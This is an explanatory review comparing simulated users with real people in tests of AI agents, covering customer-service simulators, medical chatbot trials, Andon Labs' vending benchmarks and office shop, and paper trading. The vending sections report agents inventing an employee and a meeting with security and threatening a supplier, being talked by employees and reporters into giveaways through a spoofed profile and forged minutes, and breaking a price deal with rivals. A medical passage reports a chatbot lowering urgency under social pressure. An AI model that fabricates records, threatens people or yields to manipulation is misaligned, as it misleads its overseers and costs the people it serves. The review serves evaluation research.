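The participants were paid to act on someone else's wishes, so they could fail in ways that a real customer could not. In one of the tasks at the 60% level, the customer wants to exchange a skateboard for a shorter bamboo one, hear every option with its price, and take the most expensive. He also wants to exchange a garden hose for the type in another order. A participant who sees the prices and sensibly picks a cheaper board fails the task, although a real customer who did the same would have got what he wanted.

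Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. They attributed the failure to the customer alone in 62.2% of the human conversations and 40.0% of the simulated ones. Some of these failures would also happen in a real shop, because real customers misread questions and forget details, but others come from misreading the brief.

To remove poor role-playing, Zhou and colleagues had a language model grade how well each participant had followed the brief and answered the survey, and kept only the conversations that passed. One of the researchers also graded 51 conversations and accepted 40, but the model rejected six of those 40. Careless participants probably succeed less often, so the filter may have raised the 63.6% figure and made the simulators look closer to people. An impatient participant who skims the agent's questions would fail the filter,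 but real customers could behave the same way.

The studies also differ on whether participants should copy the customer's personality. Zhou and colleagues used a grading model to check that they did, while Seshadri and colleagues deleted lines such as "You are detail-oriented" from the briefs. In its human test on the newer τ²-bench tasks, *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) also drops instructions to be mysterious or secretive and lets people behave as they normally would. Removing these instructions gives a better picture of how people write, but not of how they behave when their own money is at stake. People who had really lost a fare might well have been angrier than the participants. On the 50 tasks that Zhou and colleagues used to test their new prompt, only 1.3% of participants' messages contained emotional language, the same share as with the original simulator.

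### Models trained to imitate users

Most simulators are models trained to be helpful assistants and then told to play a customer. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) argued that this is the wrong starting point, because an assistant writes complete, orderly messages and tends to go along with suggestions. They trained a model, UserLM-8b, to predict the user's messages in about 344,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. UserLM-8b varied its wording about as much as real users do and was much better than GPT-4o at recognising when a conversation should end.

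On τ-bench, UserLM-8b scored only 62.0 on the User-Sim Index, likely because of how it was trained. Naous and colleagues deliberately described each user's aim in general terms and left the details to the model, but a τ-bench brief is full of details that the customer must repeat accurately. In their tests, when UserLM-8b requested help with mathematics and programming, it often added demands that were not in the brief, such as a name for the function, while GPT-4o rarely did. An invented demand about a refund could make a τ-bench task impossible to pass. UserLM-8b also sometimes introduced itself to the agent as a customer service agent.

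Naous and colleagues found that GPT-4o's score as an assistant fell from 74.6% with GPT-4o simulating the user to 57.4% with UserLM-8b, and called the lower figure more realistic. They had no results from human users on those tasks to compare it with. One would expect a lower score with a realistic user, but also with a confused one.

Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *HumanLM* that imitation has a different weakness, which is that a model that copies someone's style may learn to use emojis and miss that the person disagrees. They trained HumanLM to infer the person's beliefs, goals and emotions before writing a reply, using news comments, book reviews, Reddit posts, political blogs, emails and chats. In a test, 111 people answered a Reddit post and compared their answers with the models' attempts. They rated 55.9% of HumanLM's answers as mostly similar or nearly identical to their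 own, against 45.0% for the best alternative. Yet HumanLM-opinion, the version that Zhou and colleagues tested, came last on the index with 46.9. Learning to predict people's opinions is poor preparation for simulating a customer who is returning a product.

Simulated users can pass for real ones in some settings. *SWE-Together* (2026) describes a simulated user for coding agents. Four people compared pairs of conversations, one with a real user and one with the simulator, and picked the simulator as the real user 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. That result doesn't establish whether coding agents succeed equally often with real and simulated users.

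Two papers from October 2026 measure how often the agent succeeds as well as how closely simulated customers resemble people. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained a simulator at Meta on human conversations, users' explanations of why they wrote each message, and 13 awkward habits, such as refusing to clarify a request or gradually changing what they want. They report that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded on 82.4% to 84.4% of τ-bench tasks when leading general-purpose models played the customer, compared with 63.6% when people did. With small models that had no special training, the agent's success rate was about 15 or 16 points lower than with people. With every simulator trained for the purpose, including earlier ones, the success rate differed from the rate with people by at most 10.3 points.

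The human figure is identical to the one Zhou and colleagues obtained with GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues reused it, some of the apparent 20-point gap comes from GPT-5.5 being a better agent, and a simulator that looks well calibrated here may be too difficult. Only new conversations between people and GPT-5.5 would settle this.

In *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) compared several methods of simulating customers with 483 of Zhou and colleagues' human conversations, and kept GPT-5.2 as the agent. Their own method, CUE, learns from about 170,000 conversations how people's behaviour differs from a typical simulator's, then writes short instructions that any language model can follow. A language model also judged whether the agent, the customer or the software had caused each failure.

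| Who played the customer | Agent's success | Share of failures caused by the customer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 61% | 21% |
| UserLM-8b | 22% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, ordinary brief | 70% | 29% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini with CUE | 71% | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini with profiles from real chats (RealUserSim) | 56% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, ordinary brief | 40% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite with CUE | 73% | 15% |
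| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite with generated personas (PPol) | 27% | 88% |

UserLM-8b's low score comes mostly from its own mistakes. When Kantharuban and Mueller left out failures caused by the customer or the software, the agent's success rate was 70% with UserLM-8b and 75% with people. A simulator can also come close to the human success rate while causing many of the failures itself. RealUserSim with GPT-5.4 Mini came within 5 points of the human figure, but the simulated customer caused 59% of the failures, so a developer studying them would often be looking at the simulator's mistakes rather than the agent's.

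The personas in the last row come from the method in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*. With them, Gemini's messages scored highest for naturalness, but the method had used the same measure to design the personas, and the agent's success rate moved further from the human figure. CUE moved the agent's success rate with Gemini as the customer from 21 points below the human figure to 12 points above it. It brought no such improvement with GPT-5.4 Mini as the customer, where an ordinary brief already put the agent's success rate about 9 points from the human figure.

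The direction of the error depends on which model simulates the customer. Zhou and colleagues found that most general-purpose simulators were too easy, but Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite with an ordinary brief was too hard, so a firm can't correct every simulated score by subtracting the same amount. These results also don't show whether an agent that scores higher than another with simulated customers would score higher with real ones, because each study had people talk to only one agent. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5.2, and Seshadri and colleagues used GPT-4o.

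## Medical advice: simulated patients compared with members of the public

Unlike a τ-bench agent, which changes the shop's database itself, a medical chatbot can only advise, so the outcome depends on what the patient does. In a 2026 poll cited by *CARE-Bench* (2026), 32% of US adults had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a doctor or other provider.

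*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested how well chatbots help people make that decision. The Oxford team ran an experiment with 1,298 adults in the UK, then repeated it with the same scenarios, chatbots and questions but with a language model in place of the participants.

### Ten scenarios and four groups

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios in which someone falls ill in everyday life. In one, a 20-year-old engineering student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Each scenario gives symptoms, lifestyle and medical history, and includes irrelevant details so that the reader has to pick out what matters. The doctors revised each scenario until they agreed on the right level of care: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't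 know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

Participants did up to two scenarios each. They chose a level of care and named every medical condition they thought relevant. The choice of care counted as correct only if it matched the doctors' choice, while the named conditions counted as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list.

Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to four groups. They gave 340 people GPT-4o, 343 people Llama 3, and 314 people Command R+, a model that searches the internet before it answers. The other 301 were a control group and used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group produced 600 responses.

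The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the three models. The table shows the averages, together with the results from the simulated patients.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right care |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patient using a chatbot | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Person using a chatbot | Under 34.5% in every group | Under 44.2% in every group |
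| Person in the control group | Over 40% | No significant difference from chatbot users |

The figure of over 40% for the control group comes from Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. Bean and colleagues report that the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. The control group mostly searched the web, yet did better than people using a chatbot that could nearly always name the illness. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

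### The same experiment with simulated patients

GPT-4o played every simulated patient. Bean and colleagues gave it the full scenario, both questions, and a prompt adapted from earlier research on simulated medical conversations. They instructed it to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, use everyday words and short messages, and not invent symptoms. It then talked to one of the three chatbots until it had answered both questions. Ten runs for each combination of scenario and chatbot produced 300 conversations. Bean and colleagues added these simulations after registering their plan for the main study, to help explain that study's results.

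The chatbots scored higher alone than people did when using them. The simulated patients reproduced a little over half of that drop in naming conditions, but none of it in choosing care. They chose the right care 57.3% of the time, about as often as the chatbots alone, while the overall rate among people was 43.0%. A reviewer who had only the simulation would have concluded that patients who consult a chatbot choose care as accurately as the chatbot does alone.

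The simulated patients also varied far less than people. In 26 of the 30 combinations, the simulated patient chose the right care in all ten runs or in none, so repeating the runs added little information. Bean and colleagues treat all 300 conversations as independent when they give the 57.3% a margin of error of 5.6 points. If each combination counted as a single observation, the margin would be about 18 points.

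A simulation that overstates success could still be useful if it identified the scenarios that people find hardest. To check this, the researchers fitted a line predicting people's score on each scenario from the simulated patients' score. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, people did too, while a slope of 0 would mean that the simulated score did not help predict people's score.

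| Chatbot | Slope for choosing care | Slope for naming a condition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

The slopes for choosing care are low partly because nearly all the simulated scores were 0 or 100%. With such scores, a slope of 0.33 means that people using GPT-4o did roughly 33 percentage points better on the scenarios that simulated patients always got right than on those they always got wrong. That difference would help show which cases need attention, but it rests on only ten scenarios, and the slope for Command R+ could easily be zero. For naming conditions, the simulated scores did not help show which cases need attention with any of the chatbots.

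One possible reason for the mismatch is that the prompt didn't tell the simulated patient to forget a symptom, fixate on the wrong one or doubt good advice. GPT-4o may also have mentioned the telling symptoms because it recognised them. It could name a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases when given the scenarios directly, and an instruction to have no medical knowledge doesn't remove what it learned in training.

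### Where people's conversations failed

The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of conversations with GPT-4o users, 67.0% with Llama 3 users and 73.2% with Command R+ users, an average of about 69%. About 26 percentage points of the loss therefore came from conversations in which the chatbot never mentioned a relevant condition, and at least 34 from conversations in which it did but the participant left that condition out of the final answer.

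Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of scenario and chatbot, to see why chatbots missed conditions they could identify from the full scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the participant never mentioned further symptoms. One person whose scenario described gallstones didn't tell Command R+ where the pain was or how often it came. The chatbot suggested indigestion, according to *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a New York Times article syndicated in The Star.

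Two participants given the cinema scenario, which describes bleeding around the brain, told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One added that the headache had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o told that person to go to the emergency department. It told the other, who had left out this detail from the scenario, to rest in a dark room. GPT-4o could have avoided the error by asking how the headache began. Bean and colleagues instead treat the different advice as inconsistency, since the messages were so similar.

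The chatbots also made mistakes. Two began with a correct answer and added wrong ones when the participant supplied more details. Another focused too much on a passing mention of Saudi Arabia. One recommended calling a partial US phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number.

When a chatbot suggested a correct condition, participants still had to recognise it. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. An answer needed only one correct condition, so a participant who listed every suggestion would have been right about 69% of the time. Some participants narrowed the conversation by asking, for example, whether stress could be the cause. One deliberately withheld information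 to test the chatbot's answer.

### Old models and invented illnesses

An OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times that the company had phased out the GPT-4o model used in the study. The spokesperson said current ChatGPT models were much better at health questions and about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. Science News describes the models in the study as state of the art in late 2024, and so accurate that improving their medical knowledge would have been difficult. Adam Mahdi, the study's senior author, told the magazine that "the problem was interaction with people".

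Asking more follow-up questions should bring out some of the missing symptoms, and would probably have helped the person with the headache. It would help less with participants who received a correct suggestion but did not use it, and they accounted for most of the loss. The simulated patient was GPT-4o, so a newer simulator might behave more like real people.

Newer products can still give bad advice about how urgently a patient needs care. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a test of ChatGPT Health by Ramaswamy and colleagues. In more than half of the emergencies, the chatbot advised the patient to be seen within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. In borderline cases, when the message mentioned that family or friends thought the symptoms were minor, the chatbot was much more likely to change its recommendation, usually to less urgent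 care. The test didn't measure what patients would have done after getting this advice.

Ethan Goh, who leads a medical AI research network at Stanford University, objected that people may talk to a chatbot differently about their own health than about a made-up case. Someone in pain knows where it hurts without consulting a paragraph of text, and can answer questions the scenario's writers never thought of. Bean and colleagues accept that their experiment leaves out urgency and stress, and say they used written scenarios to avoid putting participants at risk. They suggest moving to more realistic tests once chatbots succeed in tests like this one. The objection makes the 34.5% a less reliable estimate of what happens to real patients. It matters less for the comparison with simulated patients, which worked from the same text and still failed to predict what people did with it.

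Developers are trying to make simulated patients communicate less clearly. *VeriSim* (2026) adds adjustable communication problems, and human evaluators rated the resulting conversations 4.05 out of 5 for realism. As with simulated customers, simulated patients can write realistic messages without making realistic decisions. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compares simulated patients with human actors because privacy rules make real patients' conversations hard to obtain. Actors trained to present a case may leave out less information than the people in the Oxford study did.

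### From patient actors to a clinic

Google's diagnostic chatbot, AMIE, has been tested first with actors and then with real patients. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, published in *Nature* in 2026, reports that AMIE's plans for tests and treatment were non-inferior to those of primary care doctors, meaning that they weren't worse by more than a set margin. The doctors didn't do better in any of the areas assessed. Google describes the study as a blinded comparison with 21 doctors, using patient actors.

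In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) then tried AMIE with 100 patients at a Boston clinic between April and November 2025. The developers had refined its prompts partly through conversations with simulated patients. Each patient chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. A doctor watched by screen sharing, ready to stop the conversation if there was a risk of harm or if the patient became distressed or asked to stop. No doctor had to stop a conversation, but on three occasions the doctor commented, for instance to correct AMIE when it placed a past operation in the future.

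Real patients caused problems that scripted actors would not. Two wanted to discuss something other than the complaint on their record, and had to leave the study because it excluded pregnancy and mental health. Others couldn't get the technology to work. After 50 conversations, the team had to replace the underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because responses were too slow.

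Of the 100 patients, 98 attended their appointments. AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis, taken from the patient's records eight weeks later, in 88 of the 98 cases. It ranked that diagnosis first in 55. These figures may overstate AMIE's accuracy, because the clinic's doctors received its list before seeing the patient, and in 52 cases no test confirmed the diagnosis.

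Reviewers who didn't know who had written each plan rated AMIE's and the doctors' plans about equally safe and appropriate, but found the doctors' more practical and cost-effective. In the actor study, doctors had no advantage. The difference could be a sim-to-real gap, or it could have arisen because the clinic's doctors had met the patient and could read AMIE's transcript, while AMIE had only its own conversation.

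The 90% success rate is most comparable to the 69% of Oxford conversations in which the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition. AMIE is designed to interview patients before offering a diagnosis, so it may well lose less information at that stage, although the cases were different. The clinic's patients had already booked an appointment, and staff had ruled out emergencies, so the study couldn't test whether AMIE's advice would lead someone at home to seek the right care.

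Other trials have followed real patients into their consultations with a doctor. The review *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* describes a randomised trial in China of PreA, a chatbot that takes a patient's history and sends the specialist a report. It gives results for 2,069 participants. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes when patients had used PreA on their own, compared with 4.41 minutes without it, and patients found it easier to communicate with the doctor.

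In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), by contrast, patients randomly given access to a chatbot found communication less smooth and were less inclined to follow the doctor's advice. Their doctors prescribed less and ordered more tests, mainly when the doctors described themselves as open to patients' input. PreA reported directly to the doctor, which may explain why communication was better in its trial, but the trials also differed in other ways. A simulated conversation that ends when the patient closes the chat would show none of these effects.

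## A vending business: simulated customers, then a real office

A refund request or a chat about symptoms is usually over within minutes, but a shopkeeper may serve the same customers for months, and they remember how the last purchase went. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, first had language models run a simulated vending machine, then put one in charge of a real shop in an office.

### A formula in place of customers

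*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) simulates a vending business in which the agent starts with $500 and a twelve-slot machine, and pays a $2 daily fee. The agent can search the web, exchange emails, check its stock and balance, and keep notes. A second agent stands in for a human worker and fills the machine, sets prices and collects the cash on the first agent's instructions. A run stops after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row.

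To buy stock, the agent looks up real wholesalers and writes to them. The next day, GPT-4o answers in the wholesaler's place, using information about the firm from a web search. If the agent sends a proper order, the goods arrive a few days later.

The simulated customers can't write. A program calculates their purchases from three numbers that GPT-4o chooses once for each product: a normal price, the number sold per day at that price, and the price elasticity, which sets how strongly sales respond to a change in price. Suppose a drink has a normal price of $2, sales of eight a day and an elasticity of −1.5. If the agent charges $2.50, 25% more than normal, sales fall by 1.5 × 25%, or 37.5%, to five a day. The program then adjusts for the weekday, month, weather and variety of products in the machine, and adds random noise.

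The score is the agent's final net worth, which counts its cash, any cash still in the machine, and its unsold stock at wholesale prices. Backlund and Petersson ran nine models five times each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average of $2,218, but its worst run ended at $476 without a single sale. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged $907. For a human baseline, one person with no preparation played for five hours and finished with $844. This baseline is loose because it comes from one attempt covering 67 simulated days, while o3-mini lasted up to 222 days.

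Most failures began when the agent told the worker to stock new goods on the morning they were due, before they had arrived, and got an error. A person would check again that afternoon, but in one run Sonnet announced that the business had closed, then wrote to the FBI to report the continuing $2 fee as a cybercrime. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between such breakdowns and when the agent's memory filled up.

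### The shop in Anthropic's office

The real shop opened in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, it had a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it for about a month under the name Claudius. Employees could write to it on Slack, a workplace messaging service, to request products or report problems. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee. The customers and goods were real, but the suppliers were simulated. Because the agent's email tool couldn't send real emails, Andon Labs' staff played the wholesalers without telling it.

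The agent sold snacks and drinks until an employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal. Other people then wanted metal cubes too. It quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, and sold many at a loss. Buying a large number of the cubes caused the steepest fall in the shop's value.

Employees also talked the agent into discounts. It handed out codes, reduced prices it had already quoted, and gave away items including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it gave Anthropic staff 25% off when they made up 99% of its customers. The agent agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but was offering them again within days. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which sold for $15 online, the agent replied only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time, it told customers to pay into a Venmo account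 it had made up.

On 31 March, the agent described a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee named Sarah. When a real employee pointed this out, the agent threatened to find another restocking service and claimed to have signed its contract in person at the Simpsons' home address. The next morning, it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees told it that a language model can't wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It then wrote notes of an invented meeting with security, attributing the episode to an April Fool's joke, and returned to normal. Anthropic could not establish the cause.

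| Feature | Vending-Bench | Project Vend, first phase |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Nine models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
| Customers | A formula for each product's daily sales | Anthropic employees |
| How customers affect the agent | They buy more or less | They also request products, haggle, joke and give false information |
| Suppliers | GPT-4o, imitating real wholesalers | Andon Labs' staff |
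| Physical work | A second agent | Andon Labs' staff, for a fee |
| Length | Up to 2,000 messages | About a month |
| Number of runs | Five per model | One |
| Result | Claude 3.5 Sonnet more than quadrupled its net worth on average | The shop lost money |

The simulation gave some warning of the identity episode, because the emails to the FBI showed that an agent could invent a crisis during a long run and try to report it. But nothing in the simulated runs suggested that the agent would give its stock away.

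### Why a demand formula can't haggle

Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, attributed most of the difference to human customers who could talk to the agent. He told PYMNTS that this "created all of these strange scenarios" (*AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*).

The demand formula calculates sales from price, date, weather and the range of products, so nothing the agent says affects them. If a drink is too expensive, a simulated customer doesn't buy it, but a real one can also ask for a discount, claim that a colleague got one, or request something that no vending machine sells. Since simulated customers never ask the agent for anything, the formula can't test whether the agent refuses requests well.

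The formula also stays the same. GPT-4o picks a product's elasticity once and the program stores it, so customers respond to prices on day 100 exactly as they did on day one. Anthropic's employees learned from their own exchanges with the agent, and in a shared Slack channel they could learn from other people's too. Suppose a certain request for a free item works one time in 50. If every customer phrased the request independently, the agent would keep giving away about 2% of the items people asked for. But once someone posts wording that works, others can copy it, and the next 50 attempts may nearly all succeed. A simulation with thousands of independent customers could measure the 2% accurately and still badly underestimate losses after the wording spreads.

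Replacing the formula with user simulators like those in τ-bench would let customers bargain. But each τ-bench customer starts afresh from a written brief, so a simulated customer could ask for the tungsten cube only if a developer had thought of it first. The simulated customers would also need a shared memory of which tactics had worked on the agent, and a reason to keep trying after they had everything they needed. Many of Anthropic's employees had such a reason, because they were trying to make the agent misbehave for fun.

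Petersson's explanation is plausible, but this was not a controlled comparison, because the model, the tools and the task all differed. Two of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's five simulated runs had also failed to increase its net worth, so a loss in one real shop would not be surprising even if the simulation were accurate. The way the shop lost money is stronger evidence for the explanation, since discounts and gifts played no part in the simulated failures. A better test would run the same model in two similar offices and let customers message it in only one.

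### Better results, then new tricks

Andon Labs soon had seven real machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms. By August 2025 the machines had taken more than $14,000 from over 500 users, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), but none of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from staff. At most of the machines, people tried to fool the agent several times a day. One agent offered $50 of store credit for $1. A customer ordered $50,000 of credit for $1,000, and the agent then let him pay the $1,000 with that credit. It later asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled the orders from that promotion.

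Another group copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each. No sale went through because a person still had to approve the final purchase. This check kept the stakes low, as in a live pilot, but it also means the machines' accounts understate what unsupervised agents would have lost.

For the second phase of the office shop, Anthropic switched the agent to Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5. Its account, *Project Vend* (2025), also describes new tools that showed the agent what it had paid for each item, tracked customers, and collected payment before it placed an order. Under new instructions, the agent had to research the price and delivery time before replying to a request. The shop expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

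Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Discounts then fell by about 80% and free items by half. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled refunds and doubled store credits. Anthropic concluded that the business may have made money despite its chief executive, which ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its weaknesses.

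The profits don't show how much better the agent had become at refusing people, because the customers had changed too. Anthropic acknowledged that employees had grown tired of pressing for discounts and moved on to other tricks. One proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents agreed until a colleague told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts. Another reported shoplifting, and the shopkeeper tried to hire that employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. In a vote on a name for the new chief executive, an employee called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague convinced the shopkeeper, without evidence, that everyone in their part of the organisation had voted for that name, then proposed changing it to "Big Mihir". The shopkeeper then announced that Mihir had been elected chief executive.

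Anthropic then gave both versions of the set-up to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, to whom it was still new. One reporter forged board minutes that suspended Seymour Cash's powers. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock. The agent's recent profits in Anthropic's office came from live sales, but they would have been a very poor guide to how it would do with new customers.

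### What Vending-Bench 2 took from the real shop

Andon Labs used its experience with real machines to revise the simulation. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* lists the main additions as suppliers who try to exploit the agent, late or failed deliveries, and customers who demand refunds. Each run now lasts a simulated year, and the score is the average final bank balance across five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, far more than the best models make.

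In the revision, much of the bad faith comes from suppliers instead of customers. That makes the simulation harder, but in the office customers caused most of the trouble, and the suppliers were Andon Labs' own staff. Epoch AI's list doesn't include customers who bargain over prices or share tricks with each other. A single bank balance also doesn't show how an agent made or lost its money, so *AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending benchmark, measures parts of the business separately.

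In another version, called Arena, several agents run competing machines, so each agent faces opponents that can adapt to its prices. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a contest in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. But these opponents are language models with the same goal of making money, unlike an employee who writes to the agent to get a tungsten cube.

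### A store and a café

By 2026, Andon Labs considered real vending machines too easy. It opened a store in San Francisco, which a Claude agent called Luna runs, and a café in Stockholm, which a Gemini agent called Mona ran at first. Both agents hired human staff.

Mona arranged the café's electricity, internet and permits for outdoor seating. But in about its first month the café took only $5,700 and spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). The spending included set-up costs and 3,000 rubber gloves. Mona also bought 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, according to Andon Labs, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026). An Andon Labs staff member suggested that Mona ordered too much because records of earlier orders no longer fitted in the model's memory. At the store, Luna dismissed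 a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the lateness policy it had written (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*).

The original simulation gave some warning of this kind of mistake, because its agents lost track of their orders, but it gave no warning about a lack of customers. In the simulation, GPT-4o assigns every product some daily sales, so a well-stocked machine with sensible prices makes sales. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in. The original Vending-Bench score leaves out this cost.

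By then, Andon Labs had replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.5 at the café. In a conference talk, *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) reported that Gemini had given a customer a 99% discount, while GPT-5.5 was much harder to manipulate. GPT-5.5 also refused to give anything to an influencer in exchange for publicity to 17,000 followers, though the deal might have been a good one. When staff asked it to justify the opening hours, it replied that there were no sales outside them. The café had never opened at other times, so its records could not show whether anyone would have come.

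The café seemed to do better under GPT-5.5 than under Gemini, but Gemini ran it during the launch, when newspaper coverage brought unusual demand. The change of model therefore can't show whether a simulated ranking predicts a real one. Claude Opus 4.7 led the simulated results that Petersson presented, and the Claude-run store in San Francisco was doing poorly. That comparison can't show it either, because running a store is a different task from running a vending machine.

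There is no good evidence yet that Vending-Bench 2 predicts real profits better than the first version did. Andon Labs could test this by running several models on similar real machines and comparing their profits with their simulated scores. Three models would be too few, because a simulation with no predictive value would still put them in the right order one time in six by luck. With five models, the chance would be one in 120. The offices would also need similar customers, or the models would need to take turns in each office.

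### Starting the simulation from a real moment

Petersson described a second way to use live failures. Andon Labs copies a real business at a chosen moment, including everything the agent has done and read so far, then simulates what happens next. It can restart from the same moment repeatedly. Starting from a real business also makes the agent less likely to recognise that it is in a simulation, at least for the first few turns.

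One copy came from a radio station that Andon Labs let an AI agent run. A listener asked Gemini for a song strongly associated with Nazi marching, and Gemini played it. A single incident can't show how often this would happen, so Andon Labs repeated the request 25 times with each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90% of trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never played it, but a model that would play the song 10% of the time has a 7% chance of never playing it in 25 trials.

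The method gives a failure rate for a request that a real person made, which neither the live station nor an invented listener could provide. But it only works for requests that someone has already made, and the listener is simulated again from the second message on. After the agent refused, a real listener might have asked for the same song under another title.

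## Cryptocurrency trading: historical test, paper trading and real money

A paper-trading system takes its prices from a real market, so it doesn't need a formula for demand like the one in Vending-Bench. It still has to decide whether each simulated order would have found someone to trade with, and at what price. Cryptocurrency is convenient for checking those decisions because exchanges run day and night and some offer a paper-trading mode alongside real trading. In *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same trading methods on old prices, on paper and with real money, and compared all three over the same dates.

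### How a pretend order fills

An exchange keeps an order book, a list of how much people are offering to buy and sell at each price. The bid is the highest price any buyer offers, and the ask is the lowest price any seller will accept. A market order trades at once against the best offers in the book. A limit order sets a price, such as "buy at $99 or less", and waits for someone to accept it. An order fills when someone takes the other side of the trade.

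Alpaca, a US broker, explains in *Paper Trading* that its simulator fills a purchase at the current ask and a sale at the current bid, without comparing the size of the order with the quantity available. If sellers are offering 300 shares at $10.00, 500 at $10.02 and 1,000 at $10.05, a real order for 1,500 shares would take the first two lots and 700 shares of the third, at an average of $10.03. The simulator would fill all 1,500 at $10.00.

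A simulated purchase price can be correct even when it is well above the displayed price. In *Paper trade buy filling 10%+ higher than the current stock price?*, a post on Alpaca's forum, kcducttaper complained that a paper account had paid over $14 for a share priced at about $12.58. The reply explained that the displayed price is the price of the last trade, while a buyer pays the current ask. The two can be far apart for a share that few people trade. A backtest that used only the last prices would have missed this cost.

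Real orders sometimes fill only in part because too few traders want the other side. Alpaca's simulator imitates this by filling a random part of an eligible order 10% of the time, then re-evaluating the rest. According to *Paper Trading market orders fill delay*, another thread on the forum, partial fills are rarer in live trading, so the simulator is harsher than the market in this respect.

Waiting orders are harder to simulate because they form a queue. If several people offer to buy at $99, the exchange normally fills their orders in order of arrival. Most cryptocurrency exchanges publish only the total quantity waiting at each price, so a simulator has to estimate its order's place in the queue. *Order Fill*, part of the manual for the backtesting program HftBacktest, describes several ways to do this.

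Suppose the agent wants to buy 5 coins at $99, with orders for 40 coins ahead of it and 20 behind. Other traders then cancel orders for 15 coins, and the exchange publishes the smaller total. The most cautious model assumes that every cancellation came from behind the agent, so 40 coins are still ahead. A model that spreads cancellations in proportion removes 10 coins from ahead of it, leaving 30. If people then sell 35 coins at $99, the agent buys nothing under the first model and all 5 coins under the second, even though both use the same market data.

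Alpaca avoids this guess by filling a waiting buy order only when the ask falls to the agent's price. Its simulator therefore misses purchases the agent could have made from sellers who accepted its bid while the ask was still higher.

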